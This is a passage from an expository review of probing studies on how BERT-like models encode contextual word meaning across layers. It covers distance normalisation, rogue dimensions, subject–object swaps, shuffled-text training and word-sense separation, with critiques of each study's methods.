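The curve is flat largely because of how Periti and colleagues normalised the distances, though they interpreted it as evidence that context has "little or no effect" on the vector of a random replacement. They divided the average distance for one set of random replacements by the average distance for another, and the sets differed mainly in that only the first had to match the original word's part of speech. If both averages rise or fall in proportion, their ratio stays the same.

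Some invented distances illustrate this:

| | Layer 2 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average random replacement (the unit) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Random word, same part of speech | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Synonym | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.165 |
| Random word, normalised | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Synonym, normalised | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The raw distance between the random word's vector and the original word's falls by more than half from layer 2 to layer 12, perhaps because the shared sentence makes the two vectors more similar. After normalisation, the curve is flat and shows only that matching the part of speech reduces the distance by 10% at every layer.

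Periti and colleagues also tried another normaliser, replacing words with a made-up token outside the models' vocabulary, and they report that their conclusions remained the same. This makes the test less circular, because the two averages no longer come from the same kind of replacement. But the made-up token still has the rest of the original sentence around it. If context moves every vector in that position closer to the original word's vector, the token's distance will fall as well, and the ratio can still be flat. The check therefore suggests that random words behave like a meaningless token, but it doesn't show that context has little effect on either.

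The fall in the ratio for synonyms doesn't have this problem, because the calculation doesn't force that ratio to change. It is still a relative result, and measuring how much context changes any of these vectors would require the unnormalised distances.

### One small change across the whole network

A third experiment seems to contradict the second. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) also replaced single tokens but found that the distance grew with depth, except at the last layer.

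They used a 12-layer BERT further trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In each of 500 reviews, they replaced a token with its nearest neighbour, the vocabulary entry whose input vector had the highest cosine similarity to the token's own. They repeated this for the five tokens whose replacement changed the input least, and measured the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the original and altered reviews at each layer.

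The two results are compatible because the measurements cover different words. Periti and colleagues compared only the vectors at the replaced position, which start far apart and then receive the same context. Conti and colleagues compared the whole review. At layer 0, only the replaced token's vector differs, but attention then spreads the change to the other tokens' vectors.

Suppose one token in a 100-token review is replaced. At layer 0, the vector at that position differs from the original by 1 and the other vectors are unchanged, so the total distance is 1. At a later layer, the vector at the replaced position differs by only 0.6, but each of the other 99 differs by 0.2. The total distance is then √(0.6² + 99 · 0.2²), or about 2.08, which is about twice the distance at layer 0 even though the distance at the replaced position has fallen by 40%.

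The experiment also reveals little about meaning, because the tokens that changed the input least were mostly punctuation marks and numbers. Replacing a comma with a similar mark rarely changes a review's meaning. The growth in distance therefore shows that small changes spread, as we would expect from attention, but not that later layers are more sensitive to meaning.

Conti and colleagues attribute the drop at layer 12 to the further training, which adapts the last layer to classifying reviews. This is plausible, but layers 11 and 12 already differ in BERT without that training, as Ethayarajh's baselines show. Running the same replacements through the original BERT would test their explanation. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from one model and one task. They also didn't normalise the distances, so differences in vector size between layers could have affected the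 whole curve.

### How one dimension can hide a change of meaning

Euclidean distance depends on vector length, which can differ greatly between layers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that the average vector's length increased from 35 to 379 across GPT-2's layers. BERT limits such growth by normalising after each step, but this normalisation includes learned scaling factors that differ between layers. Cosine similarity avoids the problem by ignoring length, although *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) points out that length may itself carry information.

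Neither measure is reliable when a few dimensions have much larger values than the rest. Suppose a layer's vectors have only two dimensions. The first depends on the word's position, and the second is positive for financial banks and negative for riverbanks. Across a large sample of text, the first dimension has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 6, and the second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

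| Sentence | Vector for "bank" | Standardised vector |
|---|---|---|
| The bank raised its fees | (17, 1) | (−0.5, 1) |
| Last winter the bank raised its fees | (23, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| The bank eroded last winter | (17, −1) | (−0.5, −1) |

The last column uses these means and standard deviations to standardise each entry, as Alleman and colleagues did for their distortions. The next table compares the first sentence with the other two:

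| Second sentence | Distance | Cosine similarity | Standardised distance | Standardised cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sense, new position | 6 | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.6 |
| New sense, same position | 2 | 0.993 | 2 | −0.6 |

Moving the word produces a raw distance three times as large as changing its meaning does. All three uses look almost identical by raw cosine similarity. After standardisation, both measures show a clear difference between the senses.

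Dimensions like the first one exist in real models. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, examined 3.68 million token vectors from BERT-base and found that dimension 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of them. They traced this outlier to the input vector for the first position in a text, which has an extremely low value in the same dimension. The first normalisation step multiplies this dimension by an unusually large learned factor, after which the outlier appears in every token's vector and residual connections carry it to higher layers.

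To test the link with position, Luo and colleagues trained two versions of RoBERTa-base, one with position vectors and one without. Only the version with position vectors developed such outliers. This supports their account, but the other version could also lack outliers because it learned so little about language. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it was choosing between, was 354, compared with 4.3 for the version with position vectors.

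Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much such "rogue dimensions" matter at each layer. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate how much each dimension contributes to the average similarity of random words. They also recalculated the similarities of 500,000 random pairs of tokens without the dimension that contributed most, and measured how well the new values predicted the old ones. They did the same for Euclidean distance, leaving out the dimension with the highest variance. In the last two columns, 1 means the dimension makes no difference to which pairs look similar, and 0 means the original and recalculated values are unrelated.

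| Layer of BERT | Average similarity of random words | Share from the largest dimension | Cosine similarity predicted without it | Euclidean distance predicted without its most variable dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.066 | 16% | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.234 | 79% | 0.514 | 0.994 |
| 6 | 0.382 | 79% | 0.343 | 0.988 |
| 9 | 0.380 | 74% | 0.219 | 0.925 |
| 10 | 0.396 | 82% | 0.119 | 0.762 |
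| 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.434 |
| 12 | 0.370 | 69% | 0.213 | 0.990 |

At layer 11, cosine similarity depends almost entirely on one of the 768 dimensions. Euclidean distance in BERT depends much less on any single dimension, but one dimension still accounts for over half of its variance at layer 11 and hardly any at layer 12. This difference between the layers is another possible reason for the drop that Conti and colleagues found at the last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions react strongly to full stops, and punctuation was among the tokens that Conti and colleagues replaced most often.

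When Timkey and van Schijndel set single dimensions to zero, the ones that dominated cosine similarity didn't dominate the effect on the models' predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer than in other models. Cosine similarity can therefore mostly reflect information that the model hardly uses.

Other models besides BERT-base have this problem. In RoBERTa-base, the average similarity between random words is already 0.442 at layer 1 and reaches 0.745 at layer 12. In BERT-large, Luo and colleagues found that different dimensions dominate in different parts of the network and none dominates in the last layer, so corrections must be calculated separately for each layer. Training also affects similarity. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Look at the Other Side* that training a Llama model to use context on both sides of a word made random words more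 similar in all layers.

### Which findings survive correction

Luo and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero and recalculated self-similarity for 1,000 words from film reviews. The vectors of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base were then spread almost evenly across all directions. Self-similarity was higher than before but still fell with depth, so the vectors still became more context-specific. Luo and colleagues subtracted the baseline, A, as Ethayarajh had, but A was now near 0, so the factor 1 − A was close to 1 and could have produced little of the decline.

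The size of the effect is less certain. After removing five dimensions from each layer, Timkey and van Schijndel found high self-similarity in every layer of every model they tested. Context changes a word's vector more in later layers, but they concluded that even the last layers preserve the word's identity.

Standardising the vectors removes the apparent loss of word meaning in the upper layers. Ethayarajh reduced each word's vectors to a single vector and compared the results with human ratings of word similarity. On one standard test, the correlation was 0.315 for layer 1 of BERT and 0.233 for layer 12. Timkey and van Schijndel used four such tests and averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences. After they standardised the vectors, those from later layers matched human ratings at least as well as those from middle layers. Since averaging removes most of the influence of any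 particular sentence, this result concerns what words mean in general rather than their contextual meaning.

Correction can also change which layer looks best. When Luo and colleagues used cosine similarity to judge whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, removing the outlier moved the best layer of BERT-base from 7 to 10. But accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, and the best layer of BERT-large was 12 before and after.

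No single correction is clearly right. Standardisation worked best for Timkey and van Schijndel, although it didn't help in BERT's early layers. Another option is to add up absolute differences instead of squared ones, which gives large values less weight. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) recommends this kind of measure for models like GPT-2, where one dimension holds 41% of the variance. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues caution that anisotropy isn't purely a defect and may partly reflect how models encode syntax. If so, removing it could also remove information that researchers are looking for.

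The division used by Periti and colleagues only partly protects their synonym results from dominant dimensions. It cancels a component that all vectors share, but a dominant dimension that varies from word to word would still affect the distances, especially at layers 10 and 11. Recalculating the gap between synonyms and antonyms with standardised vectors would show whether it really widens with depth.

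Li and Lu's unstandardised distances work best for parsing in BERT-base at about the layers where one dimension starts to dominate. That dimension probably doesn't explain the peak, because the method parses almost equally well at layers 10 and 11, even though the dimension's influence is much greater at layer 11.

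## Swapping subject and object

"The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef" contain the same words but describe different events. If a layer's vector for "onion" captures contextual meaning, it should reflect whether the onion is doing the chopping. The distance between the two "onion" vectors can't show this on its own, so Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald combined the swap with a trained classifier in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022).

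### Training on ordinary sentences

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each layer of BERT-base to predict from a noun's vector whether the noun is the subject or the object of its verb. They used 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary English sentences. They trained another classifier on the bare token vectors, before BERT adds any information about position. That classifier can only learn which role a word usually has, for example that "chef" is more likely to be a subject and "onion" an object.

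They used its guesses to sort the test nouns by whether their roles were usual. Both nouns have their usual roles in "The man held the umbrella" and unusual ones in "The umbrella protected the man". The classifiers were accurate from layer 0 onwards for nouns in their usual role. For the other nouns, classifiers on the early layers still predicted the usual role. Their predictions shifted gradually over layers 1 to 6 and became accurate only in the second half of the network.

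An average over all nouns hides most of this shift. Suppose 80% of nouns have their usual role, and a classifier gets 95% of those right but only 25% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 81%. If accuracy on the others rises to 85% at a later layer, overall accuracy rises only to 93%. This may be one reason why the largest gains in edge probing, which also used ordinary text, came in the first few layers.

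However, some of the improvement on unusual nouns is automatic. These are by definition the nouns that the bare-vector classifier got wrong, so another classifier would probably get some right just by making different mistakes.

### Testing on swapped sentences

The swap test avoids this problem because it doesn't select nouns by their usual role. A program searched the annotated text for verbs whose subject and object were full nouns, both singular or both plural, and swapped the two nouns. Papadimitriou and colleagues then applied the same classifiers without retraining them. On the bare token vectors, the classifiers must make the same prediction for "onion" in both sentences. In the higher layers, they labelled both the original and the swapped sentences with high accuracy. GPT-2 behaved similarly.

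The test controls for memorisation, because a classifier that had only memorised "onion" as an object would fail on the swapped sentence. It also controls for which words occur together. Without position vectors, BERT would give "onion" the same vector in both sentences, so any difference must come from word order.

Swapping the subject and object usually leaves a sentence grammatical and gives it a definite meaning that differs from the original's. A shuffled sentence often describes no clear event, so it's hard to say what a layer should represent.

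Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, offer a formula that helps to show what a swap isolates. They approximate a sentence's vector as a sum of word-role pairs, followed by a linear transformation. Before that transformation, "the actor will see the chef" is

f(actor) ⊗ r(subject) + f(see) ⊗ r(verb) + f(chef) ⊗ r(object)

Here f is a vector for a word, r is a vector for a role, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. Subtracting the same expression for "the chef will see the actor" cancels the verb and leaves

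[f(actor) − f(chef)] ⊗ [r(subject) − r(object)]

If a model ignored roles, the second bracket would be zero and the swap would change nothing. If the two nouns have similar vectors, the swap changes little even in a model that represents roles well. For the sentence vectors of ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, the approximation explained over 90% of the variance. But Zhang and McCoy's sentences all followed one template, with the subject always the second word, so the result may reflect position rather than grammatical role. It also covers only the final sentence vector.

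Papadimitriou and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that their classifiers simply labelled the earlier noun as the subject. They trained and tested classifiers on sentences in which no word had moved more than two places, which should roughly preserve noun order. For nouns in unusual roles, accuracy was close to chance. This suggests that rough position isn't enough to identify a noun's role, but the two-place limit doesn't always preserve noun order. For example, "The chef chopped the onion" can become "chopped the onion chef the", which reverses the two nouns. Some of the failure in short clauses could come from such reversals.

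The swaps are also less clean than the onion example. The program swapped only the nouns, not their modifiers, so "A girl raises her hand" became "A hand raises her girl". The word "her" is still a clue that an object follows, because it usually refers back to the subject. Other results barely make sense, such as "the inches become a few plants tall".

Despite these flaws, the test is good evidence that context overrides a word's usual role by the upper half of BERT-base. It explains less well why Li and Lu's method works best at layer 10, since role information is already available several layers earlier.

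### Subjects and agents

Grammatical role only partly reflects meaning. In "The onion was chopped by the chef", the onion is the subject, but the chef does the chopping. The swap test uses active clauses, in which the subject is usually also the agent (the one who acts), so a layer could pass the test by representing only syntax.

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive version ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a swapped version ("The author saved the lawyer"). Human raters judged the passive to be more similar to the original, because it describes the same event. In BERT, however, the token that stands for the whole sentence had a vector closer to the original's in the swapped version than in the passive. This held across layers, even though the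 study standardised the vectors.

However, similarity mainly reflects what dominates a vector, so it can miss other information the vector contains. The passive also adds the words "was" and "by", while the swap adds no words. Zhang and McCoy's formula suggests that exchanging two similar nouns, such as two professions, should have only a small effect.

To look for weaker traces of meaning, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences with 12 different structures, such as "It was the milk that the man gave the woman". They trained classifiers to judge whether two sentences had the same agent, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was mostly below 60% with the sentence vectors, but 79% with the attention weights of a single head in layer 11 of BERT. In most structures, this head gave more weight to the agent than to the person affected, wherever each appeared in the sentence.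 Layer 11 calculates these weights from the output of layer 10, so the word vectors in layer 10 must together contain information about who acts. The sentence token may be a poor place to look for this information.

Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, raise another objection to automatic swaps. Many of these swaps pair a living thing with a lifeless one, so a model might rely on animacy instead of a general representation of roles. This objection seems to weaken the classifier's result less than it weakens tests of whether a sentence is plausible, because the classifier gives "onion" different roles in the two sentences even though it is lifeless in both.

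Lee and colleagues' own test used 120 pairs in which both nouns were people, such as "which customer the waitress served" and "which waitress the customer served". For each layer, a classifier predicted from the verb's vector whether the verb was plausible. Accuracy reached about 70% in BERT-large and 80% to 90% in RoBERTa-large, with a marked rise in the middle layers. In RoBERTa-large, it then fell from 90% to 70% in the final layers.

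This is a harder test of contextual meaning, because the vector must reflect both the roles and what waitresses and customers usually do. The object also comes first in both versions, so treating the earlier noun as the subject would give the wrong answer. With only 120 pairs, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the rise in the middle layers fits the results of Papadimitriou and colleagues.

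*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) reverses the design by changing the word order of Greek sentences and keeping the roles. Greek marks subjects and objects by their endings, so the verb can come before or after its subject without changing the event. Word order was easiest to decode in the middle layers, and accuracy fell towards chance in the last ones. This would fit the late layers keeping the event but discarding the word order. But the classifiers used only four summary numbers per sentence, such as the mean and variance of the vectors, and the experiment didn't test whether the roles remained decodable. The models also processed text only from left to right, unlike BERT.

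### Models trained on shuffled text

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, asked how much masked language models need word order. They trained RoBERTa-base on books and Wikipedia after shuffling each sentence so that no word kept its place. They then trained the model further on ordinary sentences for each of a set of standard language tasks, and it scored on average only 3.3 points below a normally trained one. They concluded that masked language models succeed largely by learning which words occur together.

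They also tested the last layer of each model with the ten sentence tests that Jawahar and colleagues had used. The table shows the five semantic tests and the syntactic test that depends most clearly on word order. The last column is for a model trained on words drawn at random from the whole collection, which removes even the information about which words share a sentence.

| Test | Ordinary text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
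|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 87.8% | 87.9% | 68.5% |
| Number of the subject | 85.1% | 83.5% | 71.3% |
| Number of the object | 75.9% | 83.4% | 66.6% |
| A noun or verb randomly replaced | 58.4% | 56.5% | 50.1% |
| Two joined clauses swapped | 70.9% | 57.0% | 56.3% |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 81.8% | 58.4% | 57.4% |

Scores on four of the five semantic tests hardly depend on natural word order in training. The replaced-word test matters most because it was the 2019 work's best evidence for semantics in the top layers. The model trained on shuffled sentences scores only two points lower on it, so the test may mainly measure which words tend to appear together. Co-occurrence is a kind of context, but it is the same whether the chef chops the onion or the onion chops the chef.

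Tests without a trained classifier showed a much larger difference. When the models had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a hidden verb, accuracy fell from 91.2% with ordinary training to 59.0% with shuffled training. A classifier trained on ordinary sentences can apparently make up for much of what a model failed to learn.

Shuffled training doesn't remove all information about order, as Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) argue in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting rare ones into pieces, so the pieces of a word stayed together in the right order, and the model could learn from them which positions are adjacent. Short sentences also keep some of their original pairs of adjacent words by chance.

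To measure how much word-order information remained, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of two words came first in an ordinary sentence. Accuracy was 80.4% for the normally trained model, 71.8% for the one trained on shuffled sentences, and 50.2% for one without position vectors.

A model can have this information without using it to interpret a sentence. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader has to know who explained the theory to work out who "he" is. On a set of such sentences, the normally trained model scored 73.5%, the shuffled one 62.9%, and the one without position vectors 63.1%. On a larger set, they scored 62.9%, 55.7% and 52.7% respectively, so position vectors helped the shuffled model a little on that set.

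These findings don't undermine the swap test, since a model that encoded only which words occur together would fail it. However, a model could perhaps pass by encoding each word's position but not what that position means. Neither group ran the swap test on the shuffled models, which would be a good control. If those models passed, BERT's own success would be much weaker evidence that it encodes meaning.

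### Four sentence patterns

Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, studied who does what on a more abstract level. An argument structure construction is a sentence pattern that contributes a meaning of its own. They collected 800 sentences from fiction, 200 for each of four constructions:

| Construction | Example | Meaning of the pattern |
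|---|---|---|
| Resultative | She painted the wall red | causing a change of state |
| Caused motion | He pushed the cart into the garage | causing something to move |
| Ditransitive | She gave him a book | transferring something to someone |
| Way | He fought his way to the top | making progress through an action |

Liu and Wu measured how well each layer of BERT-base separates the constructions, using the vector of the sentence token. They calculated the average distance between sentences with the same construction, subtracted the average distance between sentences with different constructions, and adjusted for the number of dimensions, so more negative values mean better separation. The best value was about −0.072, at layer 4, and Liu and Wu describe layers 3 to 7 as specialising in separating the constructions. Layers 4 to 7 also showed the largest differences between constructions in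 attention to the object.

Although the groups were less distinct in the later layers, classifiers identified the construction with over 90% accuracy from layer 2 to layer 12, so the later layers hadn't lost the information. At layer 1, accuracy was near the chance level of 25%, which is odd because the object in every "way" sentence is the word "way". A classifier given the object's vector should reach about 50% just by recognising that word and guessing among the other three constructions.

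Unlike the swap test, Liu and Wu's measure doesn't hold the words constant. Each construction has typical words or word classes, such as "way" or an adjective after the object, so a layer could use these clues to separate the four groups without representing transfer or motion. In the swap test, the same noun appears with the same other words but has to receive opposite labels. The peak at layer 4 therefore shows where the sentence patterns look most distinct, and it doesn't conflict with the finding that unusual roles become reliably decodable only in layers above the middle. Comparing sentences with the same verb and nouns, such as "She threw the boy the ball" and "She threw the ball to the boy", would remove many of the clues from individual words, though these two sentences also differ much less in meaning than the four constructions do.

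## Telling word senses apart

"Apple" names a company in "Apple stock rises" and a food in "Apple juice is healthy". In a model that ignores capital letters, the word's layer-0 vector is the same in both sentences, so only the other words can determine its meaning. Word senses are therefore a more direct test of contextual meaning than grammatical roles are.

### Company or food

Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, trained classifiers on each layer of BERT-base to identify a word's semantic class in context. They used Wikipedia sentences in which words are labelled with 34 classes, such as food, organisation, person and art (which includes films). Each class has its own classifier, a small neural network that takes a word's vector and predicts whether the word belongs to that class in the given sentence.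 The classifiers were trained on 35,399 words and tested on 44,250 others, so they couldn't succeed by memorising each word's usual class.

Each pairing of a word with a class had up to 100 sentences. A pairing counted as correct if the classifier got at least half of the pairing's sentences right, which gives rare and common pairings the same weight. The table gives the F1 scores, out of 100, from *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations* (2020). The paper's layers 0 to 11 are numbered 1 to 12 here.

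| Layer | F1 | Gain over the layer below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | – |
| 2 | 68.8 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 70.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 73.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 76.6 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 77.7 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 79.0 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 81.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 82.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 82.8 | 0.4 |
| 11 | 83.0 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 83.1 | 0.1 |

Zhao and colleagues concluded that context has its strongest effects in the lower layers and that higher layers represent words in context better. These findings are compatible because the first concerns how much each layer adds to the score, while the second concerns the total score. Layers 2 to 5 add 12.1 points, about two thirds of the total gain after layer 1. Layers 6 to 9 add 5.8 points, and layers 10 to 12 add only 0.7. The score is still highest at the top because each layer keeps most of what the layers below contributed.

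The top two layers together add only 0.3 points, and on the development sentences, layer 12 scored 0.1 points lower than layer 11. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these layers mainly serve to predict hidden words. Their experiments with further training also suggest that upper layers adapt to the model's task. After they trained BERT to tag parts of speech, the original classifiers' score at layer 12 fell from 83.5 to 7.2, while scores in the lower layers barely changed. New classifiers reached 73.5 at layer 12, so most of the information was still there in a different form.

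For comparison, averaging BERT's layer-0 token vectors over the whole sentence gives an F1 of 67.0, and averaging pretrained fastText vectors gives 70.7. BERT passes the first score at layer 2 and only just passes the second at layer 3. Much of the earliest layers' performance could therefore come from encoding which words are in the sentence, without encoding how they relate to "apple".

The scores also measure more than the choice between senses. The test has 77,706 word-class pairings for 44,250 words, an average of 1.76 classes per word, so at least 24% of the words have only one class. For those words, the classifier has to identify what kind of thing the word names, with no ambiguity to resolve.

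Zhao and colleagues found further evidence of this when they averaged each word's vectors over all its sentences and used the averages to predict every class the word can have. F1 rose from 74.4 at layer 1 to 80.9 at layer 10. As in Timkey and van Schijndel's test, such averages mostly reflect a word's general meaning, so later layers seem to represent that better too. The two sets of scores come from different tasks, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't isolate the contextual part.

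### How much context a sense needs

Zhao and colleagues then gave BERT between 0 and 32 words of context on each side of the target word. With no context, all layers did about equally badly at predicting the word's class. The improvement in deeper layers must therefore come from the surrounding words, not from the extra layers alone.

The first few words of context helped most. In "The Azande speak Zande, which they call Pa-Zande", "Zande" names a language, although it can also name a people. The classifiers got this wrong without context but right with two words on each side, including "speak". Performance kept improving with longer contexts, but only slightly after about four or five words on each side. Part-of-speech tagging needed even less context. A BERT model trained for that task tagged 88.6% of words correctly without context, 97.3% with two words on each side and 97.7% with the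 full sentence.

The advantage of higher layers was clearest with eight or more words of context on each side. This fits the evidence from Skrill and Norman-Haignere that a word's influence extends further in later layers. It may also explain why the early gains are so large, because the clue to a word's class is often next to it, where even the first layers can use it.

Context may have to supply the general meaning of a rare word such as "glutamate", as well as show which sense applies, because the pieces of the word mean little individually. This would explain why the averaged vectors improve with depth even though a word without context gains nothing from passing through more layers.

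### Choosing the nearest sense

The 34 classes are broad, and a trained classifier might find distinctions that barely affect the distances between vectors. Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados (2022) used finer senses in *LMMS Reloaded*, taken from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and trained no classifier. For each layer, they averaged a word's vectors over the SemCor sentences where it is labeled with a given sense. "Mouse" gets one average vector for the animal and another for the computer device. A new occurrence of "mouse" gets the sense whose average vector is closest to its own by cosine similarity.

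They compared 14 models on 14,645 annotated words from another collection of texts. BERT-large scored 53 at layer 0, 68 at layer 6, 71 at layer 12, 75 at layer 23 and 72 at layer 24. About two thirds of the rise to the peak came in the first quarter of the network, so early gains aren't specific to Zhao and colleagues' classifiers.

The last layer was never the best in this comparison. The next table gives the best layers for ten of the models, first when the method chooses only among a word's own senses, and then when it chooses among the senses of all words. The last column shows how F1 changes from the second-to-last layer to the last on a separate standard test, again with only the word's own senses as candidates.

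| Model | Best layer, word's own senses | Best layer, all senses | Change at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 11 of 12 | 7 | −0.8 |
| BERT-base, lower case | 11 of 12 | 5 | 0.0 |
| BERT-large | 23 of 24 | 11 | −0.6 |
| BERT-large, lower case | 23 of 24 | 11 | −0.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 10 of 12 | 4 | −1.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 15 of 24 | 8 | −2.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 8 of 12 | 5 | +1.0 |
| ALBERT-large | 10 of 24 | 9 | −0.4 |
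| ALBERT-xlarge | 12 of 24 | 7 | −4.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 7 of 12 | 4 | −4.3 |

Two other versions of BERT-large, trained by hiding whole words instead of word pieces, did best at layers 23 and 17 when choosing among a word's own senses. XLNet-base did best at layer 10 of 12 and XLNet-large at layer 8 of 24.

The best layer is much lower when all senses are candidates, because the task then requires identifying the word as well as its sense. Loureiro and colleagues attribute the difference to information about word identity in the lower layers. A study that mixes the two tasks could therefore find that the middle layers perform best, even if the sense itself were easiest to recognise near the top.

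The exact peaks are less reliable than the table suggests. RoBERTa-large's scores at layers 14, 15, 16 and 18 all round to 75. On the standard test, layer 15 scored only 66.3, while layer 23 scored 74.0. That test included senses without annotated examples. Loureiro and colleagues estimated the vectors for these from related senses, and the estimates may have worked badly at layer 15. The drop at the last layer is more consistent, but it is small in BERT, and ALBERT-base is an exception.

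A smaller experiment with 20 ambiguous words measured how well the vectors form separate groups for each sense. The silhouette score is near 1 when vectors are much closer to others of the same sense than to those of the nearest other sense, and near 0 when the groups overlap. BERT-large scored 0.156 at the first layer, 0.384 at the middle one and 0.369 at the last, so by this measure its upper half doesn't separate senses any further. RoBERTa-large's score still rose in the upper half, from 0.180 at the middle layer to 0.210 at the last.

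### Comparing two uses of a word

*Lost in Context?* (Wang and Zhang, 2022) measured how similar a word's vectors are when it has the same sense in different sentences. In most of the seven models tested, this similarity was high in the bottom layers, lower in the middle and higher again towards the top, with a slight drop at BERT's last layer. When different words shared a sense, such as "levels" and "layers" of meaning, similarity started low and generally rose with depth. Wang and Zhang concluded that deep layers are needed to extract contextual meaning.

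These curves are weak evidence for that conclusion. They show raw cosine similarities, which anisotropy also raises in later layers. Uses of one word can also be similar just because they share the word, and the curves don't compare them with uses of the same word in different senses.

Another experiment compared a word's vectors in two sentences, such as "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water". The task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both, and the method answers yes if the cosine similarity between the two vectors is above a fixed threshold. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. BERT-base's accuracy was 63.5% at layer 1, 65.9% at layer 5, 64.5% at layer 11 and 66.9% at layer 12. Almost all of the layers were within about two points of each other.

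The position of the word caused part of the problem. When both words came first in their sentences, their vectors were similar regardless of meaning, and accuracy at layer 12 was only 53.5%. Putting "Document:" before every sentence raised overall accuracy at layer 12 to 68.3%, while no other layer exceeded 65.2%. This position bias had therefore hidden part of the last layer's advantage.

Wang and Zhang disagree with Loureiro and colleagues about layer 11 of the same model. It is the best layer for choosing the nearest sense but no better than layer 2 for judging pairs. A likely reason is that a single dimension dominates cosine similarity at layer 11. If this dimension raises a word's similarity to all of its candidate senses equally, the nearest sense stays the same. But if it raises similarity more for some words than for others, no single threshold for judging pairs will suit every word.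 In support of this explanation, Luo and colleagues found that removing this outlier dimension changed which layer was best for judging pairs.

### One changed word in Spanish

Natural sentences differ in length, topic and word position, any of which can affect the distance between two vectors. Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, controlled for this by writing short sentences that usually differ in a single word. "Compró el aceite de oliva" means "she or he bought the olive oil". Replacing "oliva" with "cocina" (cooking) preserves the sense of "aceite" (oil), while replacing it with "motor" does not.

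This contrast has the same form as those used for phrases. If a layer is sensitive to word sense, the vector for "aceite" should move further when "motor" replaces "oliva" than when "cocina" does.

The dataset has 812 sentence pairs for 102 nouns. Native speakers rated how related the noun's meanings in the two sentences were, from 1 for unrelated to 5 for identical. The average rating was 4.35 for pairs with the same sense and 2.11 for pairs with different senses.

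In BETO, a 12-layer BERT trained on Spanish, layer 6 was best at telling the two kinds of pair apart. Layer 12 was best at predicting the ratings. Cosine distance accounted for 36% of the variation in ratings at that layer, but already accounted for 35% at layer 7. Both tests fit a separate statistical model to each layer, so larger distances overall do not give a layer an advantage.

The best layers for the two tasks differ because the first task tests whether a pair of uses crosses a boundary between senses, while the second tests how closely related the meanings are. "Oil" has different senses in "olive oil" and "motor oil", but they are more closely related than the bank and bench senses of "banco". Later layers could represent degrees of relatedness slightly better while separating the senses less sharply. This is speculative, however, because layers 7 and 12 differ by only one percentage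 point.

BETO also failed to capture much of what the speakers recognised. Whether two uses had the same sense accounted for 61% of the variation in ratings, far more than the distances at even the best layer. The model's distances were too large between uses of the same sense and too small between uses of different senses.

Rivière and colleagues repeated the rating test on 11 other models. In the BERT and RoBERTa families, performance rose across the layers and then levelled off. In the ALBERT family, it rose and then fell substantially in the final layers, as it did for the two largest ALBERT models in *LMMS Reloaded*. English models showed similar but weaker patterns. Adding a full stop to each sentence improved the predictions, especially for RoBERTa, even though it did not change the meaning.

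### Middle layers or late ones

Recent work hasn't found a single best layer either. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) uses cosine similarities to score how well each layer separates word senses, with lower scores being better. The paper numbers the layers 0 to 11. BERT's score improves from 0.662 at layer 0 to 0.225 at layer 9, worsens to 0.360 at layer 10 and reaches its best value, 0.209, at layer 11. ELECTRA, a relative of BERT trained to detect replaced words, scores best at layer 6, with 0.250, and worsens to 0.542 by layer 11.

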